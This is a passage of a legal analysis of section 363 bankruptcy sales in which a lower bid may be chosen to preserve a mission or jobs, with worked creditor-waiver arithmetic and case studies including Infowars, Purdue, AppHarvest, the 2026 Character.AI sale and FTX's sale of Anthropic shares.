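The Bankruptcy Code has no rule for choosing between bids in a section 363 sale, so courts apply a business-judgment test. Russell Silberglied, a Delaware bankruptcy lawyer, explains in *Can a Lower Bid for a Debtor's Assets Be Approved as "Better"* (2021) that a court will generally approve a sale if the seller has a sound business reason for it. Many judges also ask whether the decision was reasonable, a question that is not part of Delaware's business-judgment rule for directors.

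The Bankruptcy Code does not say what a sale should achieve. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a trustee could waive a bankrupt company's attorney-client privilege. It said in passing that the trustee has a duty to "maximize the value of the estate". Courts almost always hold sellers to that goal, whether the seller is a trustee or the company's own management.

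Bidding procedures usually promise the assets to the "highest or otherwise best" bid. The law professor Christopher Hampson (2025), in *Bankruptcy Fiduciaries*, traces this kind of wording to state-court disputes over sales by trustees and executors. The word "best" lets a seller accept a lower headline price, usually for one of these reasons:

- *The buyer takes on debts.* A bid of $6 billion that also assumes $1 billion of the lab's debts can be worth more to creditors than $6.5 billion in cash.
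- *The sale closes sooner.* A lab losing $100 million a week would do better with a bid $500 million lower that closed six weeks earlier.
- *The sale is more likely to close.* The higher bidder may still need financing or regulatory approval.

In *Bakalis* (1998), a trustee was selling shares in a small neighbourhood bank in Queens. He turned down $11.2 million from a competing bank, whose offer let it withdraw in several ways, and accepted $10.5 million from a group that included some of the Queens bank's officers and directors. In *160 Royal Palm* (2019), the seller rejected a bid worth up to $1 million more because the bidder was litigious and had defaulted on an earlier deal. The courts approved both choices.

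Hampson reads these cases as evidence that sellers have more room to act on their values than lawyers often assume. Silberglied treats them as cases about money, in which the lower bid was worth more once the court allowed for risk. Silberglied's reading seems closer to what the courts decided, but it still helps a lab's directors. If the highest bidder is a competitor that needs antitrust clearance, or a foreign company that needs a national-security review, the directors can prefer a more careful buyer on grounds of risk, without mentioning the mission.

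One court did reject a much higher bid to protect a non-financial interest. In *Dewey Ranch Hockey* (2009), an Arizona bankruptcy judge found that the higher bid for a hockey team could not adequately protect the National Hockey League's right to control where its teams played. A mission trust would have a weaker argument for the same treatment, because the league had rights over the team itself, while a trust with a special class of shares has rights only against the company.

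### Bids that save jobs

The closest cases to a contest between price and mission concern jobs. The formalwear maker After Six had already closed and laid off its workers when it sold its assets in 1993. It chose the highest bidder over Genesco, which had offered less but said it would employ the former workers. Both the workers' union and the creditors' committee supported Genesco's bid. The judge wrote that he was "somewhat appalled" by the company's indifference to jobs, but he approved the sale because the choice belonged to the company. He added that he would have approved the lower bid if the company had chosen it.

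That remark was not part of the ruling, and Silberglied found no later case that had relied on it to accept a lower bid. The question came up again in 2020, when BJ Services, a bankrupt Texas company, was selling equipment. One bidder offered $1 million and said it would try to save up to ten jobs. A secured lender made a credit bid of $1.1 million. The company chose the lower bid and the lender objected, but they settled before the judge ruled.

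Silberglied doubts that courts should defer to directors who make this choice. Directors know more than judges about whether a buyer can raise the money or how long the company's cash will last. But once they have decided to sell the whole business, accepting less to save jobs is a policy choice that a judge can make just as well. He would let the seller argue for the lower bid but require it to prove its case. He expects courts might consider jobs when two bids are close and otherwise put creditors first.

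He suggests an exception for public benefit corporations, because they have announced in advance that profit is not their only purpose. Like Hollander and Elliott's argument about nonprofits, this is fairer to a lender than to someone the company has injured.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2020 would have gone much further by requiring courts to approve whichever bid best preserved jobs, however much less it paid than the others. It did not become law. A similar rule for AI safety would settle how courts choose between bids for a lab, but it would also let a bidder win with a very low offer by promising to be careful.

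### Hampson's case for the balancing duty

Hampson argues that a public benefit corporation's directors must keep balancing profit against the public benefit after the company files for bankruptcy. He first made the case in *Bankruptcy & the Benefit Corporation* (2022) and developed it in the 2025 article. His example is a delivery company whose charter commits it to the environment and the local economy. He asks whether the company must replace its costly green trucks with cheaper ordinary ones once it is bankrupt.

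His first argument is about the purpose of the case. In *Weintraub*, a chapter 7 case, the Supreme Court based the duty to maximise value on a statutory instruction to chapter 7 trustees to "collect and reduce to money" the estate's property. Chapter 11 exists mainly so that a company can agree a plan with its creditors and carry on. Hampson concludes that whoever runs a chapter 11 estate has a duty to keep the business intact while a plan is possible, and so should keep the green trucks on the road.

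His second argument relies on section 959(b) of title 28, which requires a bankrupt company to manage its property according to state law. Delaware's balancing duty is state law, so the company must follow it. Silberglied makes the same argument. Hampson adds that without this rule, a company could shed its public benefit status by filing for bankruptcy.

The seller therefore should not automatically accept the highest bid. Hampson proposes that courts approve the sale of a whole business in chapter 11 only if the seller shows that its bidding procedures are consistent with its duties and have broad support among creditors. The seller would also have to show that it could not achieve the same sale through a plan.

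He concedes that the balancing duty cannot change the Code's protections for secured creditors, its restrictions on section 363 sales or its rules for approving a plan. A lab's directors might therefore have a duty to consider the mission but be unable to act on it.

### Objections to both views

Hampson is right that *Weintraub* does not settle the matter. The case was about legal privilege in a liquidation and involved no competing bids. But the Court said that directors who stay in control owe essentially the same duty to creditors and stockholders as a trustee would, so courts have had some basis for applying its language in chapter 11.

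The argument from the purpose of chapter 11 is weakest when a lab sells its models, code and contracts to a competitor and then closes, because no business is left to reorganise. This is also the kind of sale that matters most here. Hampson accepts that such sales are in tension with chapter 11's purpose and thinks they should be rarer than they are. He also writes that a separate chapter 11 trustee surely could not sell an entire company under section 363, but Stream TV's trustee had sold substantially all of its assets that way a few months earlier.

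Section 959(b) is a better argument, but Hampson himself lists several problems with it:

- Courts have held that the neighbouring subsection, which allows lawsuits against trustees, does not cover claims for breach of fiduciary duty. This suggests that section 959 concerns a company's obligations to outsiders.
- The section refers to the law of the state where the property is "situated". Copies of a model may sit on servers in several states. Hampson replies that the usual rules on conflicts of law would point to the state of incorporation.
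- Courts disagree about whether the section applies in chapter 7 at all.

Against this, courts have used the section to enforce state restrictions on selling property, and a handful have applied it to fiduciary duties.

The rules on sales by nonprofits date from 2005, before any state had created the benefit corporation, so their omission of public benefit corporations is not much of an objection.

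Even if Hampson is right, the duty would seldom determine the outcome of a sale. Creditors of an insolvent lab are surely among the people "materially affected" by what it does, so directors would have to weigh their interests too. Delaware's lenient test would protect directors whether they took the higher bid or a slightly lower one.

If directors favour the mission, creditors can also ask the court to replace them with a trustee or to move the case to chapter 7. Even Hampson accepts that a chapter 7 trustee must maximise value.

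Actual cases have not tested any of this. In a summary published by the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022), Hampson said he had found one bankruptcy filing by a benefit corporation, Medolac Laboratories in Nevada, and that it did not raise these issues. AppHarvest, a larger company, filed in 2023, but a lender's credit bid left its directors no choice between bids for its two tomato farms.

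### A worked example with two bids

Suppose a lab owes $4.0 billion to a secured lender and $6.0 billion to unsecured creditors. Bid A offers $7.0 billion and accepts no limits on the models. Bid B offers $6.2 billion and agrees to keep the lab's limits. Ignoring costs, the creditors would receive the following:

| | Bid A | Bid B | Bid B with waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $7.0 billion | $6.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
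| Paid to the secured lender | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $3.0 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Unsecured claims sharing it | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Cents on the dollar | 50 | 36.7 | 50 |

Bid B is only 11% lower than Bid A, but it costs the unsecured creditors 27% of what they would have received. The secured lender gets its $4.0 billion either way and will probably prefer whichever bidder can close sooner.

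A plan would not make Bid B easier to approve. Under section 1129(a)(7) of the Code, a creditor who votes against a plan must receive at least what it would get in a chapter 7 liquidation. If Bid A would still be available to a chapter 7 trustee, any unsecured creditor could insist on 50 cents.

The last column shows what happens if creditors holding $1.6 billion of unsecured claims agree to take nothing. The other creditors share $2.2 billion among $4.4 billion of claims and receive 50 cents on the dollar, the same as under Bid A. They no longer have a financial reason to object, so the judge can approve the sale without deciding whether Hampson is right.

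The claims that creditors must waive equal total unsecured claims multiplied by the gap between the bids, divided by what Bid A would leave for unsecured creditors. Here that is $6.0 billion × 0.8 ÷ 3.0, or $1.6 billion. If Bid B were only $5.5 billion, creditors would have to waive $3.0 billion, half of all unsecured claims.

The creditors who waive payment bear the whole cost. They would have received $0.8 billion under Bid A, which equals the gap between the two bids. A foundation could achieve the same result by adding $0.8 billion in cash to Bid B, but with a waiver nobody has to raise the money.

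A waiver benefits the other creditors only to the extent that the waived claims are valid. Suppose the court later finds that the $1.6 billion of waived claims was worth only $1.0 billion. Total unsecured claims would then be $5.4 billion, and Bid A would have paid everyone about 56 cents on the dollar. The other creditors, who received 50 cents, would have been worse off by about 6 cents on the dollar. A judge would therefore want to know that the waived claims were valid before relying on the waiver.

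The lab might not need waivers if Bid A is risky. Suppose the assets would sell for only $4.0 billion if Bid A fell through. Bid A is then worth more than a guaranteed $6.2 billion only if it has more than about a 73% chance of closing. Below that, Bid B is better on purely financial grounds.

Now suppose both bids are $4.0 billion higher, so that Bid A offers $11.0 billion and Bid B $10.2 billion. Either would pay off all $10.0 billion of debt. The stockholders would receive $1.0 billion under Bid A and $0.2 billion under Bid B, so they would bear the whole $0.8 billion cost of the limits.

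The case for preferring Bid B is strongest here. The stockholders invested in a company whose directors must weigh stockholder returns against a public benefit. A Delaware board that sells control of an ordinary company outside bankruptcy must take the highest price. Hampson argues that directors of a benefit corporation may consider the public benefit even when they sell control, although commentators disagree.

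Decisions from states with more permissive rules offer some support. In a 1998 case involving Safety-Kleen, an industrial-services company, the directors favoured a merger at $27 a share over an offer of $30, partly because the lower bidder planned to keep the headquarters open. A federal court in Illinois declined to intervene. But a 10% loss is easier to defend than the 80% that stockholders would lose in this example. The stockholders could also object at the sale hearing, even though they would have no vote.

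### What a lab's creditors want

A lab's creditors would have different reasons to care about the buyer:

| Creditor | What it probably wants | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|
| Lender secured on the models or chips | Full payment, soon | The bid most certain to close |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Payment and future business | A buyer that will keep its contracts |
| Bondholders and debt-trading funds | Cash | The highest bid |
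| Employees owed pay | Wages and a job | A buyer that will keep the team |
| Business customers with prepaid credit | A model that keeps running | A buyer that will continue the service |
| People with copyright or injury claims | Compensation, sometimes a change in conduct | Depends on the claim |

None of these groups exists to protect a lab's mission. Employees may come closest, because many joined for the mission, but their unpaid wages would be a small part of the total owed.

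Suppliers are the most likely to hold $1.6 billion of claims, and they could also use a waiver for their own purposes. A cloud provider might give up its claims to help a bidder that promised to buy computing from it for ten years, whether or not that bidder cared about safety.

The creditors can also change during the case, because claims are easy to sell. Hampson warns that like-minded creditors may have sold theirs to investors in distressed debt before the company files. A fund that paid 30 cents on the dollar for unsecured claims would fight hard for Bid A, because it would make 20 cents under that bid and less than 7 under Bid B.

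Hampson proposes a "benefit committee" for creditors who care about the company's mission. The Code already allows additional official committees if creditors need them for adequate representation. Like the ordinary committee, a benefit committee could hire lawyers at the estate's expense, demand documents and take part in negotiations.

The committee would have to consist of creditors, which is a serious limitation for an AI lab because members of the public who fear a dangerous model have no claim and could not join. A university with prepaid credit might qualify, as might a foundation that had lent the lab money. The committee could not veto the sale, although the bidding procedures could require the seller to consult it.

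Members of an official creditors' committee owe duties to all the creditors it represents. In the bankruptcy of the retailer Neiman Marcus, the hedge-fund founder Dan Kamensky represented his fund on the committee while the fund was bidding for some of the company's assets. He pressed a rival bidder to drop out and later pleaded guilty to bankruptcy fraud. A cloud provider would have the same conflict of interest if it sat on a bankrupt AI lab's committee and also wanted to buy the lab's models.

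### Infowars: creditors who gave up money

The 2024 auction of Infowars resembles the two-bid example. Alex Jones, who ran the site, had falsely claimed that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was a hoax. Victims' families won judgments of more than $1 billion against him, and a chapter 7 trustee put Infowars up for sale.

A company linked to Jones's online store bid $3.5 million in cash. The owner of The Onion, a satirical publication, bid $1.75 million and planned to turn the site into a parody of itself. Families who had sued in Connecticut held most of the claims. They offered to give up enough of their share that the other creditors would receive more than under the higher cash bid, and the trustee chose The Onion.

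In December 2024 the bankruptcy judge, Christopher Lopez, refused to approve the sale. He found no bad faith, but he objected to how the trustee ran the auction, which ended in sealed bids without a live round. He did not rule that creditors may never accept less money to pursue other aims. A seller relying on a waiver should explain in advance how it will value the waiver and give the other bidder a chance to respond.

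The families then went to the Texas state courts. KIOS's *The Onion's bid to take over Infowars* (2026) reports that they supported a new deal under which a state-appointed receiver would license the Infowars name to The Onion. According to TheWrap's *Alex Jones Claims 'Massive Victory' as Court Pauses The Onion's Infowars Takeover* (2026), their lawyers had said their priority was to limit Jones's ability to spread falsehoods.

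The licence would have brought in $81,000 a month, according to *Infowars Parent Says The Onion IP Deal Would Gut Asset Value* (Keller, 2026). *The Onion's Plan to Take Over Infowars Is Once Again in Jeopardy* (Mother Jones, 2026) gives the same figure for the studio's monthly rent. If the fee only covered the rent, the families would have received very little at first.

On 29 April 2026 a Texas appeals court stopped the receiver from taking control and sent the case back to the trial court, which scheduled a hearing for 28 May (Weber 2026, *The Onion's acquisition of Austin-based Infowars is on hold*). The Texas Supreme Court later refused to lift the orders against the receiver (Law360, *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal*). In August another ruling cut a separate Texas judgment against Jones from about $50 million to about $6 million (Scripps News, *Texas court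 reduces $50M judgment against Infowars' Alex Jones*), which shows how much the size of a disputed claim can change after an auction.

At the end of April the families had still collected nothing. They could wait, because taking the website from Jones would still be worthwhile a year later. A lab's models would lose much of their value in that year, so creditors who wanted a careful buyer might run out of time.

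### Purdue Pharma: a mission written by creditors

Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, filed for chapter 11 in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over the opioid crisis. Many of its largest creditors were state and local governments. They wanted money for treatment and control over how Purdue's successor would sell opioids.

Purdue proposed to transfer its business to a new company with a public-health mission. In 2020 about two dozen state attorneys general urged the Justice Department not to support the plan, arguing that governments should not be tied to the opioid business and that a private buyer should take over Purdue.

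The bankruptcy court approved Purdue's plan in 2021, but the Supreme Court rejected it in June 2024 for reasons unrelated to the new company's mission. According to Hampson, the Court held that the Bankruptcy Code does not allow a plan to release third parties from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. The third parties were members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue.

The states then negotiated a settlement of about $7.4 billion with Purdue and the Sacklers, and Judge Sean Lane approved a new plan in November 2025. The plan transfers the business to Knoa Pharma, a company with a public-health mission and restrictions on how it markets opioids. An outside monitor checks the company's conduct, and the states help choose its board.

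Purdue shows that a bankruptcy can produce a company with stricter limits than the old one had. The creditors got this result through a plan they could vote on, as Hampson would prefer. They also had unusual power because the states among them held enormous claims, could sue as law enforcers, and had political reasons to care about more than money.

If an AI lab failed because its model had caused a disaster, the victims and the states might hold most of the claims, and they could demand limits on the model as a condition of supporting a plan. A lab that failed because it ran out of cash would have no such creditors.

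### Credit bids and AppHarvest

All of these methods work only if some money is left for unsecured creditors. Often none is left, because the secured lender can take the assets with a credit bid. Section 363(k) of the Code allows credit bids unless the court orders otherwise "for cause."

If the models of the lab that owes its lender $4.0 billion lost value, so that Bid A was now $3.5 billion and Bid B $3.1 billion, the lender would receive all the cash from either bid. It could therefore bid the full $4.0 billion it is owed at no extra cost, and a rival would have to pay more than $4.0 billion for models that nobody else valued above $3.5 billion. The unsecured creditors would get nothing from any of these bids, so they would have nothing to waive. Stream TV's lenders ended the bidding for its assets in much this way.

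One example is AppHarvest, a public benefit corporation that grew vegetables in large greenhouses in Kentucky and whose stated aims included good jobs in Appalachia. It filed for chapter 11 in July 2023 with $341 million of debt, according to ABF Journal. A company representative told The Packer that the goal was to find buyers who would maximise value and largely keep the current number of jobs (*AppHarvest seeks to sell its farms in Chapter 11 filing*). The representative spoke as if price and mission would not conflict.

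Equilibrium, an investment firm, was the largest secured creditor. It had lent $90 million in 2021 to build one of the farms and had sued to foreclose in May 2023, according to AgFunderNews' *Equilibrium & Bosch Growers submit winning bids*. It also agreed to lend about $30 million to keep the company running during the bankruptcy (AppHarvest 2023). An agreement signed the day after the filing made Equilibrium the stalking horse, according to Davis Polk's *AppHarvest chapter 11 filing and restructuring support agreement*.

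AppHarvest's bankers contacted 84 possible buyers, according to ElevenFlo's *AppHarvest asset sales and liquidating chapter 11*. Equilibrium's $113 million credit bid was the only bid for the two tomato farms, and the company cancelled the auctions. Equilibrium then leased both farms to Mastronardi Produce, which had been AppHarvest's distributor (Davis Polk's *Mastronardi Produce long-term leases*). On 14 September, less than two months after the filing, the court confirmed a plan that included broad releases for the directors and officers, according to Sidley (2023), AppHarvest's law firm.

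The farms kept growing food, so some of the mission may have survived. But Equilibrium and Mastronardi decided between themselves what the farms would do. A lender that took a lab's models could likewise choose who ran them next, and could resell them without the bankruptcy court's approval.

A secured lender often has influence over the sale even if it does not bid. In the bankruptcy of Burgess BioPower, a New Hampshire power plant, the *Order Approving Bid Procedures* (2024) required the company to consult any creditors' committee about the bids but to get the senior lenders' consent, unless those lenders were bidding. Lenders that finance the bankruptcy can also set deadlines for the sale and stop funding the company if it misses them. A short deadline favours a competitor with cash over a nonprofit that still has to raise it.

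Courts sometimes limit credit bids. Hybrid Tech had paid $25 million for a $168.5 million government loan to the bankrupt carmaker Fisker and planned to bid the debt. In 2014 a Delaware bankruptcy judge capped its credit bid at $25 million, because otherwise nobody else would have taken part. The Chinese company Wanxiang then won the auction with an offer the court valued at $149.2 million.

The judge in Fisker was protecting competition between bidders. Whether a public purpose can also be "cause" is still an open question, because BJ Services raised it but the case settled. Silberglied thinks the social benefits of a lower bid should not be enough to override a lender's higher credit bid. Other writers have asked whether a lender that knew it was dealing with a benefit corporation should have to include some protection for the public in its bid. A lab could try to get that protection in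 writing when it borrows.

People who want to protect a lab's mission could also use credit bids. Equilibrium bought AppHarvest's secured bank debt before the sale, and Hybrid paid about 15 cents on the dollar for Fisker's loan. A foundation that bought a failing lab's secured loan at a discount could bid the full amount owed, take the models and keep them under whatever limits it chose.

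## What happened to the assets of failed and nearly failed AI companies

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its models up for sale. This is the closest case so far to a sale that a frontier lab might go through, although the dispute has been about users' data and children's safety rather than a corporate mission. Earlier AI failures left fewer valuable models behind. The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX put a large block of Anthropic shares on the market, but their sale left Anthropic's charter in force.

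### Character.AI: how the company failed

Former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, historical figures and invented characters. The company reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the company's founders, a kind of deal that can end a lab's independence without a bankruptcy.

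Parents in several states sued, alleging that the chatbots had harmed their children and led some to take their own lives. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several of these cases, and that Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly on computing power and salaries. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the legal claims against it. No single lender appears to have forced the filing.

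By then, 66 of the 86 employees, including the former chief executive, had moved to Disney, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. Disney expected to pay them $180 million over three years. It offered the company $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to its technology. Creditors would share only in the licence fee.

Employees are not property of the estate, so a company can hire them without bidding at auction. The objecting states argued that the hiring had made the business less attractive to other bidders. A frontier lab could have the same problem, and a charter limit would not help, because it does not bind researchers who leave. The people who know how to run and secure a model might join a competitor before the court considers who should own it.

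Disney had also been negotiating before the filing. The court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) refers to a services agreement between the two companies dated 18 September, 24 days before the bankruptcy. It included an exclusivity and prepayment agreement. The states later told the judge that Disney had locked down the sale before the case started (Archer, 2026, *State AGs Urge Judge To Reject Character.AI IP Sale*). Whether or not that is fair, anyone who wanted to add a safety condition to Disney's original terms would have had to know in September that the talks were under way.

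### The rules of the auction

Two days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general submitted a notice of the safety and privacy issues that any sale would need to address, according to The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). The U.S. Trustee and a coalition of states then objected to the proposed bidding procedures.

At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule these objections. Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, reports from court filings that Disney kept its $700,000 break-up fee and a rival bidder for the licence had to offer at least $21.7 million. The fee is 3.5% of Disney's price, slightly above the 3% cap that Goodwin says many courts apply.

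The revised order moved the auction back by about a week, to 1 December, and removed a clause under which creditors who stayed silent would have counted as consenting. Consent is one of the five conditions for a free and clear sale, so those creditors could have lost their interests in the property. According to Realtid, the judge also declined to approve releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, and left them for separate consideration.

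The schedule still favoured the seller. General objections to the sale were due on 18 November, six days before bids were due. After the auction, parties could object only to a few matters, such as how the company had run the auction, changes to a stalking horse's contract, or the identity of a winner that was not a stalking horse. A mission trust would therefore have had to make its main objection before it knew who all the bidders were. Unless the judge allowed more time, it also could not have objected to a stalking horse's identity after the auction.

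Late in the sale process, on 14 November, Character.AI chose a new stalking horse, or lead bidder, for its platform. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had been formed the day before. It offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on certain obligations, and would receive $350,000 if someone outbid it, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). Its contract named no parent company or investors, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the backer's identity confidential.

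The states objected to an anonymous buyer, and the company then disclosed that the investment firm Octave was behind the bid. Russ (2026) reports in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed* that the judge said on 24 November he would approve the bidder's status. Disclosure is a modest concession, but a lab's stockholders or state officials could ask for it in any auction, and they can hardly judge a buyer's safety record without it.

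### The states' case against the sale

By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia. The sale covered private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. In some chats, users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with chatbots that posed as therapists. The data also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

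The states relied partly on a sentence in the privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But CBS News points out that the same policy allowed the company to disclose data, including chat transcripts, in a sale of its assets. The judge in the 23andMe case considered a similar warning enough to permit that company's sale, so the sentence the states relied on is a less certain basis for an objection than it looks.

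The states' argument from state law seems stronger. They cited section 959(b) of title 28, the provision on which Hampson bases his claim that a bankrupt public benefit corporation must keep balancing profit and mission. The states used it more conventionally, to make a bankrupt company obey privacy statutes. They also argued that "the platform itself cannot be transferred" without safeguards that consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require (quoted in Athrappully, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*, 2026). If a judge accepted that argument, a state safety law could limit the terms on which an estate sells an AI product, instead of only regulating the buyer afterwards.

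Some of these laws will apply to the buyer in any case. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The company expected to close the sale around 31 December, so the new owner would have to comply almost immediately.

The states also complained that the contract did not hold the buyer to the existing privacy policy or to users' deletion requests, and that the buyer could resell the data without telling anyone. They said that the company had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given to the court, the states or users. Bidders need such information to know what they are buying, but an official who wants to put conditions on the sale needs the same documents and may have to ask the judge for them.

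### The winning bids

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at the auction. Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the assets include the brand, website, apps and AI models, and puts the bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* puts the cash part at $24.7 million, which is about two and a half times the opening offer. Disney won its licence, along with certain legal claims Character.ai held, for $20 million.

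The states got one important change before the sale hearing, when the company said it would not transfer the accounts or associated data of users under 18. Adult users' chats would still go to the buyer so that those users could keep their accounts and chat histories. As in the 23andMe case, officials got a concession without first winning a ruling.

The company also says in its statement that the buyer "is committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" that Character.AI has upheld. A press release commitment is no more binding than any other published safety policy. The same is true of Character.AI's 2025 decision to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The states could make the buyer keep that rule only if a statute, the sale contract, or the court's order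 required it.

The outcome also shows that one estate can sell rights to the same technology to two buyers. Disney would get a permanent licence to parts of it, while Smirks and Pangs would own the models. A promise by one company would not restrict the other. A bankrupt lab could likewise license copies of its weights to one party and then sell the weights to a careful buyer, unless that buyer insisted on exclusivity and paid for it.

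As of 3 December the court had approved neither sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, but the states, joined by the consumer data watchdog reviewing the deals, asked for another seven days, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*. In October the U.S. Trustee had argued that the judge had to appoint a privacy ombudsman, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *Watchdog Seeks Privacy Guardian In Character.AI Ch. 11 Sale*. The creditors' committee was still investigating and had subpoenaed the former chief executive, now Disney's chief technology officer, according to Zigterman (2026), in *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms*.

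### Earlier failures and rescues

Builder.ai, a London company that said its AI could assemble apps with little human help, raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft. In May 2025, after the company sharply cut its revenue figures, its lender, Viola Credit, took about $37 million from its accounts, and the business collapsed. According to press reports, it owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million for cloud services. These debts support the idea that computing suppliers would be among a failed lab's largest creditors.

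Its American parent, Engineer.ai Corp., filed for chapter 7 in Delaware that June. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that the case was largely about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the technology. It therefore did little to settle how courts will treat model weights, datasets or AI licences.

Near Intelligence's bankruptcy is a better example of promises about how assets will be used, although the company sold location data and not AI models. It filed for chapter 11 in December 2023, after its board began investigating senior executives over inflated revenue. Its lender, Blue Torch, made an opening credit bid of $50 million and took over the business. Anti-abortion campaigners had used Near's data to aim advertisements at people who visited Planned Parenthood clinics, and Senator Ron Wyden urged the Federal Trade Commission to intervene. The bankruptcy terms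 reportedly restricted the use of data about visits to sensitive places. These limits came from outside pressure during the case and applied to a lender that wanted to keep operating the business.

Embodied made Moxie, an $800 robot that talked with children and relied on AI models running on remote servers. In December 2024 a funding round fell through, and the company told families that the robots would soon stop working. It later released software that lets owners run a Moxie from their own computers. As far as is known, Embodied had no legal duty to release it. The company was able to do so because its managers still controlled the technology, and they might have lost that control if it had been sold to a creditor.

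Element AI, a Montreal research company whose founders included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raised about $257 million but struggled to turn its research into products. The software company ServiceNow bought it for about $230 million in a deal announced in November 2020. ServiceNow mainly wanted the researchers and wound down most of the work for existing customers, so the sale left as little of the old business in place as a bankruptcy might have, even though Element AI was solvent.

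Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, nearly failed in 2024. Its chief executive resigned in March, and in June new investors put in about $80 million and installed new management. Press reports citing unnamed sources said that suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from about $300 million of future spending. Because the investors bought stock, the company kept its models and contracts. It had already published the weights of its best-known models, some under licences that prohibited harmful uses, and those licences stayed in force.

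| Company | Route | Main creditor or source of pressure | Price | Models, data and staff | Promise about use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (2026) | Chapter 11, section 363 sale, not yet approved | Lawsuits, state investigations and monthly losses | $44.7 million in cash for two deals | Models and adult users' data to one buyer, a licence to Disney; most staff already at Disney | Raised; minors' data excluded from the sale |
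| Builder.ai (2025) | Insolvency in Britain, chapter 7 in Delaware | Viola Credit; large cloud bills | No major sale known | Most staff lost their jobs | None known |
| Embodied (2024) | Shutdown; no bankruptcy filing known | Failed funding round | None known | Owners got software to run their robots | None known |
| Stability AI (2024) | New investment and debt relief | Suppliers, mainly of computing | About $80 million invested | Stayed with the company | Existing licence terms continued |
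| Near Intelligence (2023) | Chapter 11, sale to its lender | Blue Torch | $50 million opening credit bid | Business and data to the lender | Raised; limits on sensitive location data |
| Element AI (2020) | Sale outside bankruptcy | Investors | About $230 million | Researchers to the buyer; most customer work ended | None known |

A failed AI company's records may be worth more than its models. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* notes that buyers now seek internal messages, code repositories, customer-service logs and human ratings of a model's answers as training data for new models. A frontier lab's archive could also contain its safety research, including tests that show how to get past a model's safeguards. A sale agreement that has careful terms for the weights but transfers "all records" could give that material to a buyer nobody has vetted to receive it.

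### FTX's sale of its Anthropic shares

FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, invested $500 million in Anthropic before they filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Later funding rounds had reduced their stake to just under 8% by early 2024. Some FTX customers argued that the shares belonged to them because FTX had bought them with customers' money. These customers agreed to let the sale go ahead and argue over the proceeds later, and the Delaware bankruptcy court allowed the estate to sell the shares in February 2024.

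The estate sold the shares in two stages, at $30 each. In March it agreed to sell about two-thirds of them for roughly $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, a company tied to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, which took $500 million worth. Other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds run by Fidelity. A few months later the estate sold the remaining shares for about $452 million, and the investment firm G Squared bought the largest portion. The two sales raised more than $1.3 billion, over two and a half times what FTX had paid.

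Anthropic seems to have had some say over the buyers. Press accounts citing unnamed sources said that its founders could object to prospective investors, that the company ruled out Saudi Arabia on national-security grounds, and that the shares carried no votes. It is unclear how much of this influence was contractual and how much came from the estate's need for Anthropic's cooperation. Buyers of private stock usually want information that only the company can give them, so an estate has good reason to avoid a dispute with the company. Anthropic's objections did not keep out every foreign government, since an Abu Dhabi fund became the largest buyer.

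The bankrupt company in this case was a stockholder in Anthropic. Anthropic itself was solvent and kept its models, so its charter stayed in force and the new investors had to accept it. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt and sold Claude's weights, the charter would not have bound the buyer.

Restrictions on shares are also more durable than restrictions on models. Section 202 of Delaware's corporation law lets a company limit who may own its stock and enforce a valid limit against later holders who knew about it or whose share certificates stated it clearly. The farm cooperative's bylaws in *Schauer* had a similar effect. A lab can therefore protect itself fairly well against a stockholder's bankruptcy, but that is little guide to what would happen in the lab's own bankruptcy.

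### How a frontier lab would differ

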